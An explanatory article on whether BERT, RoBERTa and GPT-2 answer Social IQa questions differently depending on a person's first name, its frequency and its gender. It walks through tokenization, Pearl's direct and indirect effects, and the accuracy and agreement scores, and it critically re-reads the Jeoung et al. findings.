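# Name frequency and gender as sources of differential treatment by pretrained language models

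## How language models read a person's name

A language model can give different answers to the same question when only the name of the person in it changes. If the correct answer does not depend on the name, this is differential treatment. Researchers have tested whether it depends on several properties of first names, including the race or ethnicity a name suggests, its gender association (the share of its recorded bearers who are female or male), and name frequency (how common the name is). They usually use name substitution, which means filling the same text with different names and comparing the model's outputs.

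*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) uses a question roughly like this one. Alice sees the doctor for a routine checkup, as she does every four months, and hears that she needs rest. What will Alice want to do next? The choices are to call the doctor, to finish all her projects before resting, or to take time off from work. The correct answer is to take time off, and it stays the same if James replaces Alice and the pronouns change to match. If a model picks time off for Alice and the projects for James, then either the name or the pronouns made the difference.

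The question comes from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations that Sap, Rashkin and colleagues describe in *Social IQA* (2019). Each of its 37,588 questions has three possible answers. Sap and colleagues started from a collection of events, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", and paid online workers to turn them into sentences, which is when PersonX became Alex. Workers then wrote a fuller situation, a question and a set of right and wrong answers, and other workers chose the correct answer by majority vote.

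Each event existed before anyone in it had a name, which is a good reason to expect the same answer for every name. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) call the people in these questions "completely generic and interchangeable" and hold that the best answer should stay the same in most or all cases when a name changes. Most of the research on names in this task relies on this invariance assumption. The workers voted on each question with the names it already had, so their votes cannot prove the assumption. But when the event is a checkup and a recommendation to rest, it is hard to see how a different name could change the answer.

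Names in Social IQa serve one purpose, to distinguish the people in a question. In one question, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the task is to say how Alex feels. The model that Sap and colleagues tested chose an answer that suited Aubrey. An experimenter who swaps names has to keep the people distinguishable but can change everything else about the names.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build that vocabulary. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins pairs that often appear side by side in a large body of text, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, but the tokenizer has to assemble rare words from smaller ones.

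Tokenizers split rare names more often than common ones. GPT-2, one of the models that Jeoung and colleagues study, represents James as a single token but splits Andrine into two or more. Tokenizers have different vocabularies, so one can split a name that another keeps whole. An and Rudinger give the example of Nancy, which BERT's tokenizer keeps whole but those of RoBERTa and GPT-2 split into "N" and "ancy".

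Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) explains that the model first looks up each token's embedding in a table whose values it learned in training. At this stage, James has the same numbers in every sentence. The model's layers, twelve of them in the smaller BERT, then revise the numbers using the surrounding tokens, so the James who needs rest and a James who has just won a race have different representations.

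A single-token name therefore has its own entry in the embedding table, which training can adjust whenever the name occurs. A multi-token name has only the entries for its pieces, which may also occur in other words, so their embeddings reflect all of those uses. The model's layers have to build any representation of Andrine as a name by combining the pieces with each other and with the rest of the sentence.

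### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the output layer

The embeddings and the layers get their values in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict withheld words in a very large amount of ordinary, unlabeled text. The model can learn to associate names with genders even without labels. If "she" follows "Alice" in most of the text, the model will make better predictions by assigning "she" a high probability after "Alice", so training pushes it to do so.

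In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, usually adjusting all of its values. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) emphasised in *BERT* how little computation this takes. Anyone starting from their pretrained model could replicate every result in the paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning.

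Pretraining also uses far more text than fine-tuning. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words, while the Social IQa training set has about one million (33,410 questions of roughly thirty words each, counting the answers). BERT's handling of a particular name therefore probably comes mostly from pretraining.

A pretrained model predicts words and has no built-in way to choose among three answers. Researchers add one in the form of a small output layer. In the set-up that Sap and colleagues use, the model processes the situation, the question and one candidate answer as a single string, and does this three times, once for each candidate. Each string contains an extra marker token, and the model's final numbers for that marker, written h, serve as a summary of the whole. The output layer turns the summary into a score:

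l = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁)

Here W₁, W₂ and b₁ are values that the layer learns during fine-tuning, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. A further step, the softmax, converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + exp(l₃))

The model's answer is the candidate with the highest probability. Jeoung and colleagues use a simpler version, with a single linear layer on top of each model. In both versions, the added layer has learned nothing about the task before fine-tuning, which matters when comparing models with and without fine-tuning.

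Because the name is part of all three strings, replacing it can change all three scores, but the answer changes only if a different candidate then has the highest score. Suppose the scores for Alice are 4.0 for time off and 1.0 for each of the others. A new name that moves each score by a few tenths would not change the answer. If the top two scores were 2.0 and 1.9, the same small movement could reverse their order. A changed answer may therefore reflect either a near tie or a large effect of the name on the scores, and an unchanged answer does not show that the name had no effect.

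### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Devlin and colleagues at Google released the model BERT in 2018. They trained it on books and English Wikipedia, using the WordPiece tokenizer with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden tokens, which make up 15 percent of each passage, from the words on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage follows another.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. Their tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding with about 50,000 units.

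GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, predicts the next token from the ones before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, excluding Wikipedia pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). It uses byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and comes in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

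The direction of prediction affects which words a model can use to represent a name. When BERT or RoBERTa processes the first "Alice" in the checkup question, its representation of the name can draw on the doctor, the advice and the pronoun that come later. GPT-2's representation can draw only on the words before the name, so the model has to connect the name to later words when it processes those words.

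Current systems surpassed all three models long ago. On Social IQa, the larger version of BERT answered 64.5 percent of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 84 percent for people and 33 percent for random choice. Some of that score did not depend on the person in the question. When Sap and colleagues removed the situation and the question, leaving only the three answers, the model still got 45.5 percent right on a separate development set.

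Researchers kept using these models because they are well understood and anyone can download them, fine-tune them on modest hardware and inspect every layer. GPT-2 took a little longer to become this available. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model for fear of malicious use and releasing a much smaller one first, with larger versions to follow in stages.

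### Two ways to count a name

A name can be rare among people without being rare in text, or the reverse. Jeoung and colleagues count names in 139 years of American birth records, which list the sex and number of children given each name. Wolfe and Caliskan count how often each name occurs in a model's training text. This is harder because developers have not made most of those collections public, so they worked from reconstructions, such as an open copy of GPT-2's web pages and a Wikipedia download from the period of BERT's training.

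Birth records are easy to get and give one count per name that can be used for every model, but they only indirectly measure how often a name appears in training text. Leuven and Navajo, two of the least frequent names that Jeoung and colleagues show, are rarely given to children. But Leuven is a Belgian university city and Navajo is the name of a people and their language, so both words must occur many times in Wikipedia, though almost never as a first name. Conversely, a name that was popular with parents a century ago may seldom appear on web pages from the 2010s. A name's frequency in training text can also differ between models, since GPT-2's training text excluded Wikipedia and BERT's relied on it. A finding about "rare" names is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether rarity was measured in birth records or in training text.

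### First names as stand-ins for gender

Social IQa questions don't state a person's gender, and apart from the pronouns, the name is often the only sign of it. Birth records let researchers measure how strongly a name is associated with a gender. In the American records for 1990, Wolfe and Caliskan found 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys named Taylor, which makes the name about 52 percent female. Names with a far more lopsided split are the useful ones for an experiment. Names remain imperfect signs of gender, and *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys the resulting problems of validity and ethics.

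Social scientists were changing the names on job applications to test for discrimination long before anyone ran similar tests on language models. British researchers sent employers matched written applications as early as 1970. In the best-known American experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés White-sounding names and half African-American-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for the others. Because the names were assigned at random, the economists could attribute the gap to the names. Gender mattered much less. In sales jobs, résumés with women's names received somewhat more callbacks than those with men's,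 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names more carefully than many later studies of models have. They picked candidates from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many of the people questioned did not hear them as African-American, although both were distinctively so in the birth records. The economists also conceded that a name on a résumé only suggests race, and that some employers may not have noticed the name. A language model cannot skip the name, because it processes every token it receives. But a name that belongs mostly to one gender in the records can still carry little gender association inside the model, particularly if it is rare in the training text.

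Models are much easier to test than employers in one respect, because a researcher can give a fixed model the same question with hundreds of different names and see exactly which ones change the answer. An employer who has seen Emily's résumé cannot look at it afresh with Lakisha's name at the top, so the economists had to send different résumés and compare averages over thousands of them. But a model's answers are harder to interpret than callbacks, which are plainly good for the applicant. When a model predicts that James will finish his projects, it has made a mistake about him, but it has not obviously treated him worse than Alice.

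### Where the answer should depend on the name

A model's answer should depend on the name when the name identifies a particular person. An and Rudinger give the example of asking when Adam Smith was born. The answer is 1723, but for Bessie Smith it is 1894, so a model that gave the same year for both would get at least one wrong.

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found that pretrained models associate some first names with famous people, even without a surname. For example, the models predict Trump as the next word after Donald. The researchers consider this helpful in some contexts, and it clearly would be in a news report about the White House. They object to it when the text gives no reason to think of anyone famous. In a Social IQa question about a Donald who has just come back from a checkup, for instance, the invariance assumption holds for him as it does for Alice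 and James.

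## Direct and indirect effects of a name, and how accuracy and agreement are scored

If a model's answer to the checkup question changes when James replaces Alice, the cause could be the name, the pronouns that change with it, or both together. Jeoung and colleagues separate these possibilities with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second.

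Their graph has three variables: the name N, the pronouns NP and the model's prediction Ŷ. The direct effect is the name's effect on the prediction along the arrow that connects them. The indirect effect passes from the name to the pronouns and then to the prediction. The pronouns are called a mediator because they lie in the middle of this path.

The arrow from name to pronouns stands for a habit of English writers, who use "she" for Alice and "he" for James. The model has no part in it, because it receives text in which someone has already chosen both. Jeoung and colleagues write the prediction as

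ŷ = f(t(n, np))

where f is the model and t is the template, a question with empty slots for the name n and its pronouns np. An experimenter fills both kinds of slot and can put "he" after Alice as easily as "she", which makes it possible to measure the two paths separately.

### Setting a name by hand

To test whether a name affects a model's answers, an experimenter can intervene by changing the name in a question and leaving everything that does not depend on the name as it was. Comparing error rates on Social IQa questions that already contain Alice with those that already contain James would prove little, since the Alice questions might be harder. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl (2001) writes an intervention as do(X = x), meaning that someone outside the system has fixed the variable X at the value x.

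To find out how much of a drug's benefit is direct and how much comes indirectly, from the aspirin that patients take for the headaches it causes, a researcher would have to observe the same patients both with and without the drug. That is rarely feasible, so Pearl devotes much of the paper to the assumptions under which other data can be used instead. A language model can be observed under both conditions, as the comparison with employers showed, so Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, could apply Pearl's definitions to GPT-2 directly. Their mediators are neurons and attention heads inside the model, whereas the mediator in the name study is a word in the text.

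### Total, controlled and natural effects

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the definitions. The outcome is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, "take time off from work", for each combination of name and pronoun.

| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| James | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Alice | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Every effect compares a new value with a reference value. Here the reference is James, and the change is to Alice.

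The total effect includes the change in pronoun as well as the change in name. It is the probability for Alice with "she" minus the probability for James with "he", or 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when the experimenter changes the name but holds the pronoun at one chosen value. It is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 with "he" throughout and 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20 with "she" throughout. Because each value of the mediator can give a different controlled direct effect, a researcher has to say which one is meant.

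The natural direct effect keeps the pronoun that was there before the name changed. James came with "he", so the natural direct effect is 0.10, the same as the controlled effect at "he". The two differ when the reference names come with different pronouns, because the controlled effect uses one pronoun in every question, while the natural effect keeps the pronoun that came with each question's original name.

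Pearl gives an example in which this choice determines whether there is a direct effect. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because aspirin intake stays at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is positive. Similarly, a model might treat Alice differently from James only when the text says "she". The natural direct effect of changing James to Alice would then be zero because the pronoun stays "he", and an experimenter who tested only "he" would miss the difference.

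The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the name stays James but the pronoun becomes the one that would have gone with Alice, which is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. This effect has no controlled version, because holding the pronoun constant blocks the indirect path, but no variable can be held constant to block the name's direct effect.

Pearl regards the natural direct effect as a literal translation of a test from discrimination law. In a 1996 ruling he quotes, an American appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". Everything else includes the employee's qualifications, even if race or sex influenced them earlier in life. Applying the test to names would mean changing Alice to James and keeping every other word the same, including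 pronouns, even if the sentence then sounds odd.

In the invented example, the natural direct effect (0.10) and the natural indirect effect (0.05) add up to 0.15, but the total effect is 0.25. The remaining 0.10 appears only when "Alice" and "she" occur together. In a linear model, where each variable adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the two effects do add up to the total. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the reverse change, from Alice to James, the indirect effect is measured by keeping the name Alice and changing "she" to "he", which gives 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15. Subtracting that from 0.10 gives the total effect of 0.25.

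The total effect can differ considerably from the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) describes a hypothetical training programme that raises students' chance of passing an exam by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 0.32 and the natural indirect effect is 0.035, which add up to only 0.355 because homework helps far more when the student is also in the programme.

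Researchers still use these definitions for language models, though not always in the same form. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, describes the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which in the invented example would make it 0.15 instead of 0.05. Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect by subtraction because the result adds no information and describes a change in the opposite direction from the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 nearly summed to the total effect, which they considered surprising for a nonlinear model. But they were measuring gender bias passing through the model's components, so their result does not rule out a strong interaction between names and pronouns.

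### The two formulas in the name study

Jeoung and colleagues define the direct effect as a difference between two lists of names, N⁺ and N⁻, summed over templates:

DE = Σₜ ( E⁺[Ŷ | T = t] − E⁻[Ŷ | T = t] )

E⁺ is the average score when the names in one list fill template t, and E⁻ is the average for the other list. The two lists are either the most and least frequent names (MOST and LEAST) or male and female names. The researchers then use a t-test to judge whether chance could explain the difference between the averages.

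The paper describes the direct effect as an effect that does not pass through any intermediate variable, which would make it a controlled or natural direct effect. But the intervention in its formula replaces the pair (n, np) with a new pair (n′, np′), so the pronouns can change together with the name. If they do, the formula measures Pearl's total effect.

How much pronouns contribute to the measured effect of a name depends on which lists are compared. When common male names are compared with rare male names, every name takes "he", so the pronouns contribute nothing and the total effect equals the controlled direct effect at "he". When male names are compared with female names, every pronoun in the template changes too, so a "direct effect" of gender measured that way would include the effect of the pronouns. A comparison of all common names with all rare names is free of pronoun effects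 only if both lists contain about the same share of women's names or if the pronouns make little difference.

For the indirect effect, the name stays fixed and only the pronouns change:

IE = Σₜ Σₙ ( E⁺[Ŷ | T = t, N = n] − E⁻[Ŷ | T = t, N = n] )

Here E⁺ and E⁻ are averages over two sets of pronouns, such as "she" and "he", for the same name in the same template. The researchers' example is Pat, a name that can go with either pronoun. They do not state how they convert a predicted answer, which is a letter, into a number they can average.

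The formula resembles Pearl's natural indirect effect if the change of name under study would also change the pronoun. Changing James to Alice changes "he" to "she", so keeping James and changing only the pronoun isolates the pronoun's contribution. The resemblance does not hold for frequency. Replacing James with a rarer man's name leaves "he" unchanged, so Pearl's natural indirect effect of frequency through the pronoun is zero. The formula can still produce a sizeable number for a list of rare names, because the model may answer differently when "he" becomes "she". That number measures the model's sensitivity to pronouns when the name is rare. It is best read as a controlled effect of the pronoun, not as evidence that rarity affects the prediction through pronouns.

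### Mediators and confounders

Jeoung and colleagues introduce the indirect effect as a sign of "potential confounding factors", but in the next sentence they call the pronouns an intermediate variable (a mediator), which matches their graph. A confounder, in the strict sense, is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. If writers preferred the name Alice for stories set in hospitals, and hospital stories were harder for the model, the setting would be a confounder because it would influence both the name and the number of errors. The model would then make more errors on stories with Alice even if the name itself had no effect.

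Holding the setting constant removes a false effect and leaves the true effect of the name. Name substitution does this by putting every name into every template. Holding the pronoun constant removes a real part of the name's effect, which is sensible when measuring the direct effect but a mistake when measuring the total effect. Name substitution cannot make the pronoun irrelevant, because the choice of pronoun depends on the name.

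Some of the confusion comes from the word "confounder". Pearl notes that authors disagree about what counts as one, and that some include any variable associated with both cause and outcome. Pronouns would qualify under that loose definition. The name is a genuine confounder of the pronoun's effect on the prediction because it influences both, so measuring that effect requires holding the name fixed, as the indirect-effect formula does.

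Name substitution still leaves a name's frequency confounded with its other properties, because an experimenter can assign any name to any question but cannot change how common the name is. Andrine, for example, is rarer than James, but it is also longer, and the tokenizer splits it. A difference between common and rare names is therefore an effect of swapping those particular lists, and attributing the difference to frequency requires further evidence.

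### The accuracy score

The formulas for the two effects average a score. Jeoung and colleagues use two scores, one for accuracy and one for agreement. Despite its name, the accuracy score is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct, so its average over many names and questions is the error rate.

To compare two lists, the researchers take a relative difference:

d(X′ → X) = ( d(X′) − d(X) ) / d(X)

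The list after the arrow is the baseline. For MOST → LEAST, the formula subtracts the score for the least frequent names from the score for the most frequent names, then divides by the score for the least frequent names. The researchers interpret a positive agreement value as meaning that predictions for rare names diverge more, which confirms this order. If they applied the formula to errors in the same way, a positive accuracy value means that the model makes more errors on common names. For example, error rates of 0.33 for common names and 0.30 for rare ones would give 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10, which is ten percent more errors but a difference of only three percentage points.

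A relative difference can look large when the baseline is small. Vig and colleagues also divide by a baseline. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, and the total effect was 92.6. For error rates, the formula would divide by zero if the model answered a question correctly for every name in the baseline list. The relative difference in errors therefore makes sense only after averaging over many questions.

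### The agreement score

Agreement does not depend on which answer is correct. For one question and a list of N names, let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the number of names for which the model chooses each of the three answers. The score is

d_AGR = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

The score is the probability that two different names, drawn at random from the list, lead the model to the same answer. The denominator counts all ordered pairs of different names, and the numerator counts the pairs in which both names get the same answer.

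The study uses lists of 200 names, which gives 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible draws. Suppose the model chooses time off for 150 names, the projects for 40 and the call to the doctor for 10. Then 150 × 149 + 40 × 39 + 10 × 9 = 24,000 draws match, so the agreement is 24,000 / 39,800, or about 0.60. The agreement is 1 if all 200 names get the same answer and about 0.33 if they split as evenly as possible (67, 67 and 66).

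With 200 names and three possible answers, many names must share an answer, so the score cannot fall below about a third. Jeoung and colleagues nevertheless give its range as 0 to 1, with 0 for no agreement. A model that picked its answer at random for each name would also score about a third on average. The researchers describe their score as a modification of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among people who sort items into categories. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but their version omits this step. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement, the score of 0.60 would be about 0.40.

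If one name out of 200 gets a different answer from the rest, agreement falls from 1 to 0.99, and if two names share a different answer, it falls to 0.98. If agreement is 0.918 for common names and 0.900 for rare names, the relative difference is (0.918 − 0.900) / 0.900 = 0.02. A difference of that size can be statistically significant even if the answer changes for only a few names per question.

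### Equal accuracy with unequal agreement

Two lists of 200 names can have the same error rate but very different agreement. In this example, the model answers two questions, and whenever it gets a given question wrong, it chooses the same wrong answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 200 names right | 200 names wrong | 50% | 1.00 |
| List B | 100 right, 100 wrong | 100 right, 100 wrong | 50% | 0.50 |

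In List A, the model gets one question right and the other wrong regardless of the name, while in List B, whether it is right depends entirely on the name. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two lists.

Jeoung and colleagues chose agreement partly for this reason and partly because many real questions have no definitive answer. Agreement also depends on how varied the errors are. If the model's wrong answers for 100 names in List B were split evenly between the two wrong options, agreement would fall from 0.50 to 0.37 with no change in accuracy. The researchers interpret lower agreement for rare names as a sign that the model's errors on those names are less consistent with each other, but lower agreement can have another cause. In List B, the model's errors on each question are identical, and agreement is low because the model is right for some names and wrong for others.

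The agreement score also misses some differential treatment because it measures how much answers vary within a list, not whether two lists get the same answers. Suppose the model chooses the call to the doctor for all 200 common names and the projects for all 200 rare ones. Agreement is 1 in both lists, so the relative difference is 0, and accuracy is equal because both answers are wrong, even though swapping a common name for a rare one always changes the answer.

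### Why lower agreement can be unfair

If List A and List B belonged to two groups of people, both groups would get correct answers half the time. But within List B, two people with the same problem would often get different answers only because their names differed. This harms nobody in a social reasoning test, but people have reason to object when a decision about a loan or a complaint depends on an irrelevant detail. If this happens more often to people with rare names, the burden is also unequal.

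A similar measure appeared earlier in research on automated decisions about people. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) define self-consistency as the probability that two models, trained by the same procedure on different samples of the data, agree about one person. Like the agreement score, it counts matching pairs, but it compares retrained models instead of names. Each decision has only two possible outcomes, so the lowest possible score is about a half. They trained 100 simple models to predict whether people would reoffend. All 100 agreed about one person but split evenly over another, so the prediction for that second person depended on which model was used.

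Error rates can be similar across groups even when many predictions are arbitrary in this way. Using a different type of model on the same reoffending data, Cooper and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, the lowest possible, although average error rates differed little by race. Self-consistency was also practically the same across racial groups. In a second dataset, predictions were less consistent for men than for women. The researchers argue that arbitrariness can amount to discrimination in cases like this, where one group systematically gets more of it.

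Equally accurate models may or may not disagree in their predictions, so the amount of disagreement has to be measured case by case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of more than 17,000 releases, they built sets of similarly accurate models and found that the models agreed with each other substantially more than in the theoretical worst case.

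Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, applies the distinction to a case closer to name substitution, where the model stays fixed and the input changes. Two language models rewrote consumer complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, under instructions to keep every fact. Three systems, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they received money, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. This disagreement rate is in effect one minus the agreement score. Priest concludes that audits should report group gaps and individual instability as separate outcomes.

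Most of that instability had little to do with the groups. In the one system that allowed a detailed breakdown, the styles accounted for about 1.6 percent of the variation among versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from incidental wording, which model did the rewriting, the order of the options, and random noise. Low agreement across names could likewise reflect a model that is close to a tie and would change its answer after almost any edit. Comparing two name lists partly controls for this, because the questions, and therefore the near ties, are the same for both. If agreement is still lower for one list, the cause must be something about its names or the pronouns that come with them.

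A model's answers can agree across names and still be wrong. On the second question in the example, the model gives everyone in List A the same wrong answer but gives half of List B the right one, so a person with that question would be better off in List B. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about self-consistency, which can be perfect when every prediction is wrong. A lower agreement score for rare names is thus evidence that the model's answers depend more on which rare name is used. Only the accuracy score can show whether the model also makes more mistakes with rare names.

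## Direct effects of name frequency in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

After fine-tuning on Social IQa, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 made about as many errors on the rarest first names in American birth records as on the most common ones, but their answers agreed slightly less across rare names than across common ones. Jeoung and colleagues conclude from this that the frequency of a name has a direct effect on a model's predictions. A workshop on trustworthy language processing named the study its best long paper in July 2023, according to the School of Information Sciences' *iSchool researchers receive best paper award at TrustNLP* (2023). Jeoung repeated the conclusion in a doctoral dissertation, *Examining large language models for safety and robustness* (2025). The results support a narrower conclusion, because the study compared two particular lists of names and only differences in BERT remain significant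 after a correction for the number of tests.

### Templates and name lists

Jeoung and colleagues turned Social IQa questions into templates using a coreference model from AllenNLP, a library of language-processing software. The model finds the names in a text and links each pronoun to the name it stands for, so the researchers could replace both with slots. They used separate slots for subject pronouns ("he"), object pronouns ("him") and possessives ("his").

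The coreference model scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard test, so it probably missed some pronouns or linked them to the wrong person. If it missed a "she", the word would stay in the question even when James filled the name slot. Most such mistakes should affect common and rare names alike, because both go into the same templates.

However, the wording of one example in the paper differs between common and rare names. The question is about someone who likes to party, and one of the wrong answers is "was not the party girl" for Mary and Elizabeth and "was not the party boy" for James and Robert. For the rare names Navajo and Windfield, the pronoun is "he" but the answer still has "party girl". This may only be an error in the table. If the models received the same text, though, the mismatch could have changed their answers for rare male names even if rarity itself had no effect.

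The names come from 139 years of American records. The researchers call these census data, though the counts come from applications for Social Security cards, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*. Many people born before 1937 never applied for a card, so the counts for early years are too low. Each spelling counts as a separate name, so Caitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelynn have separate totals. The agency does not correct the entries or remove ones such as "Unknown" and "Baby".

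Jeoung and colleagues took the 200 names with the most births over the whole period (MOST) and the 200 with the fewest (LEAST) from these records. James, at the top of the ranking, has 5,250,638 recorded births since 1880, according to NameAlmanac's *US Baby Name Statistics*, which summarizes the same records.

Many names tie at the bottom of the ranking. According to nancy.cc's *Top one-hit wonder baby names in the U.S. data, 1880 to today*, the records include a name only in years when at least five babies of one sex received it, so the lowest possible total is five. NameAlmanac counts 24,955 combinations of name and sex with fewer than ten births, about a fifth of all combinations in the records. Each must have appeared in only one year, since two years would total at least ten births.

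The rare names in the paper's examples fit this description. Navajo appears once, for five boys in 1891. Name Census' *Windfield* lists five boys with that name in 1917, and NameAlmanac's *Andrine vs Andi* lists five girls named Andrine in the same year. A fourth name is Leuvenia. The caption of the example table shortens it to Leuven, so the list probably does not include the name of the Belgian city. Jeoung and colleagues do not explain how they chose 200 names from the thousands with equally few births.

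### Results before and after fine-tuning

Jeoung and colleagues fine-tuned each model for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) using AdamW, a common method for adjusting a model's values, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They saved a copy of the model after every epoch, and compared the MOST and LEAST lists before fine-tuning (epoch 0) and after epoch 10. They also compared common names with rare names within each gender, which keeps the pronouns the same on both sides.

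The table below gives the relative difference in errors. A positive number means more errors on common names, according to the printed formula. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two lists did not really differ.

| Accuracy score, MOST → LEAST | GPT-2 before | BERT before | RoBERTa before | GPT-2 after | BERT after | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
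| All names | −0.07 (0.354) | 0.258 (<0.001) | −0.04 (0.534) | 0.002 (0.956) | 0.007 (0.841) | 0.004 (0.884) |
| Male names | −0.059 (0.365) | 0.275 (<0.001) | −0.018 (0.627) | −0.004 (0.906) | 0.006 (0.885) | 0.011 (0.751) |
| Female names | −0.089 (0.349) | 0.241 (<0.001) | −0.06 (0.800) | 0.008 (0.990) | 0.008 (0.800) | −0.002 (0.954) |

None of the nine differences after fine-tuning is significant, and the largest is about 1 percent. Before fine-tuning, BERT's differences are highly significant and about 25 times as large, while those of RoBERTa and GPT-2 are not significant.

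In the results for agreement, a positive number means that a model's answers agree more across common names than across rare ones.

| Agreement score, MOST → LEAST | GPT-2 before | BERT before | RoBERTa before | GPT-2 after | BERT after | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All names | −0.0004 (0.954) | 0.058 (<0.001) | 0.048 (<0.001) | 0.013 (0.02) | 0.022 (<0.001) | 0.012 (0.02) |
| Male names | 0.003 (0.748) | 0.068 (<0.001) | 0.060 (<0.001) | 0.017 (0.028) | 0.027 (<0.001) | 0.015 (0.052) |
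| Female names | −0.004 (0.691) | 0.047 (0.004) | 0.03 (<0.001) | 0.009 (0.262) | 0.016 (0.240) | 0.010 (0.036) |

After fine-tuning, all nine differences are positive and six have p-values below 0.05. The researchers base their conclusion about frequency mainly on the row for all names, where the difference is significant in all three models.

### The agreement gap in pairs of people

If agreement across rare names is 0.90, which is within the range of the researchers' plots (0.80 to 0.95), a model asked the same question about both people in 1,000 pairs with rare names gives different answers for 100 pairs. Agreement across common names is 1 or 2 percent higher in relative terms, so the number falls to about 80 for BERT, 88 for GPT-2 and 89 for RoBERTa.

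Rare names therefore have 11 to 20 more mismatched pairs per thousand than common names. Because each question has only one correct answer, at least one person in every mismatched pair gets a wrong answer. But in this example, a model that treated rare names exactly as it treats common ones would still give different answers to 8 or 9 percent of pairs, which is most of the mismatches.

The same gap looks much larger when measured as disagreement. For BERT, mismatched pairs increase by 25 percent, from 80 to 100, although agreement falls by only 2 percent. The percentage increase also depends heavily on the starting point. If agreement across rare names were 0.95, BERT's mismatches would rise by about 70 percent (from 29 to 50 per thousand), compared with about 10 percent (from 182 to 200) if agreement were 0.80. The number of extra pairs is the safer figure to quote because it hardly changes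 (18 to 21 per thousand).

### The gap during training

Jeoung and colleagues also plotted agreement for both lists over the ten epochs. They describe a consistent gap between common and rare names for GPT-2 and BERT. For RoBERTa, the gap varied from epoch to epoch, but agreement was always higher for common names.

The table qualifies this description for GPT-2. Its difference at epoch 0 was −0.0004, which is practically zero and has the opposite sign, so its gap opened only after fine-tuning began. The gap shrank from 0.058 at the start to 0.022 in BERT, and from 0.048 to 0.012 in RoBERTa.

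The researchers suggest that RoBERTa's different curve may come from its "robust optimization design", but this is a guess. RoBERTa's developers improved BERT's pretraining by using more text and training for longer, and neither change has an obvious connection to steadier answers across names. RoBERTa's gap at the end is also almost the same as GPT-2's.

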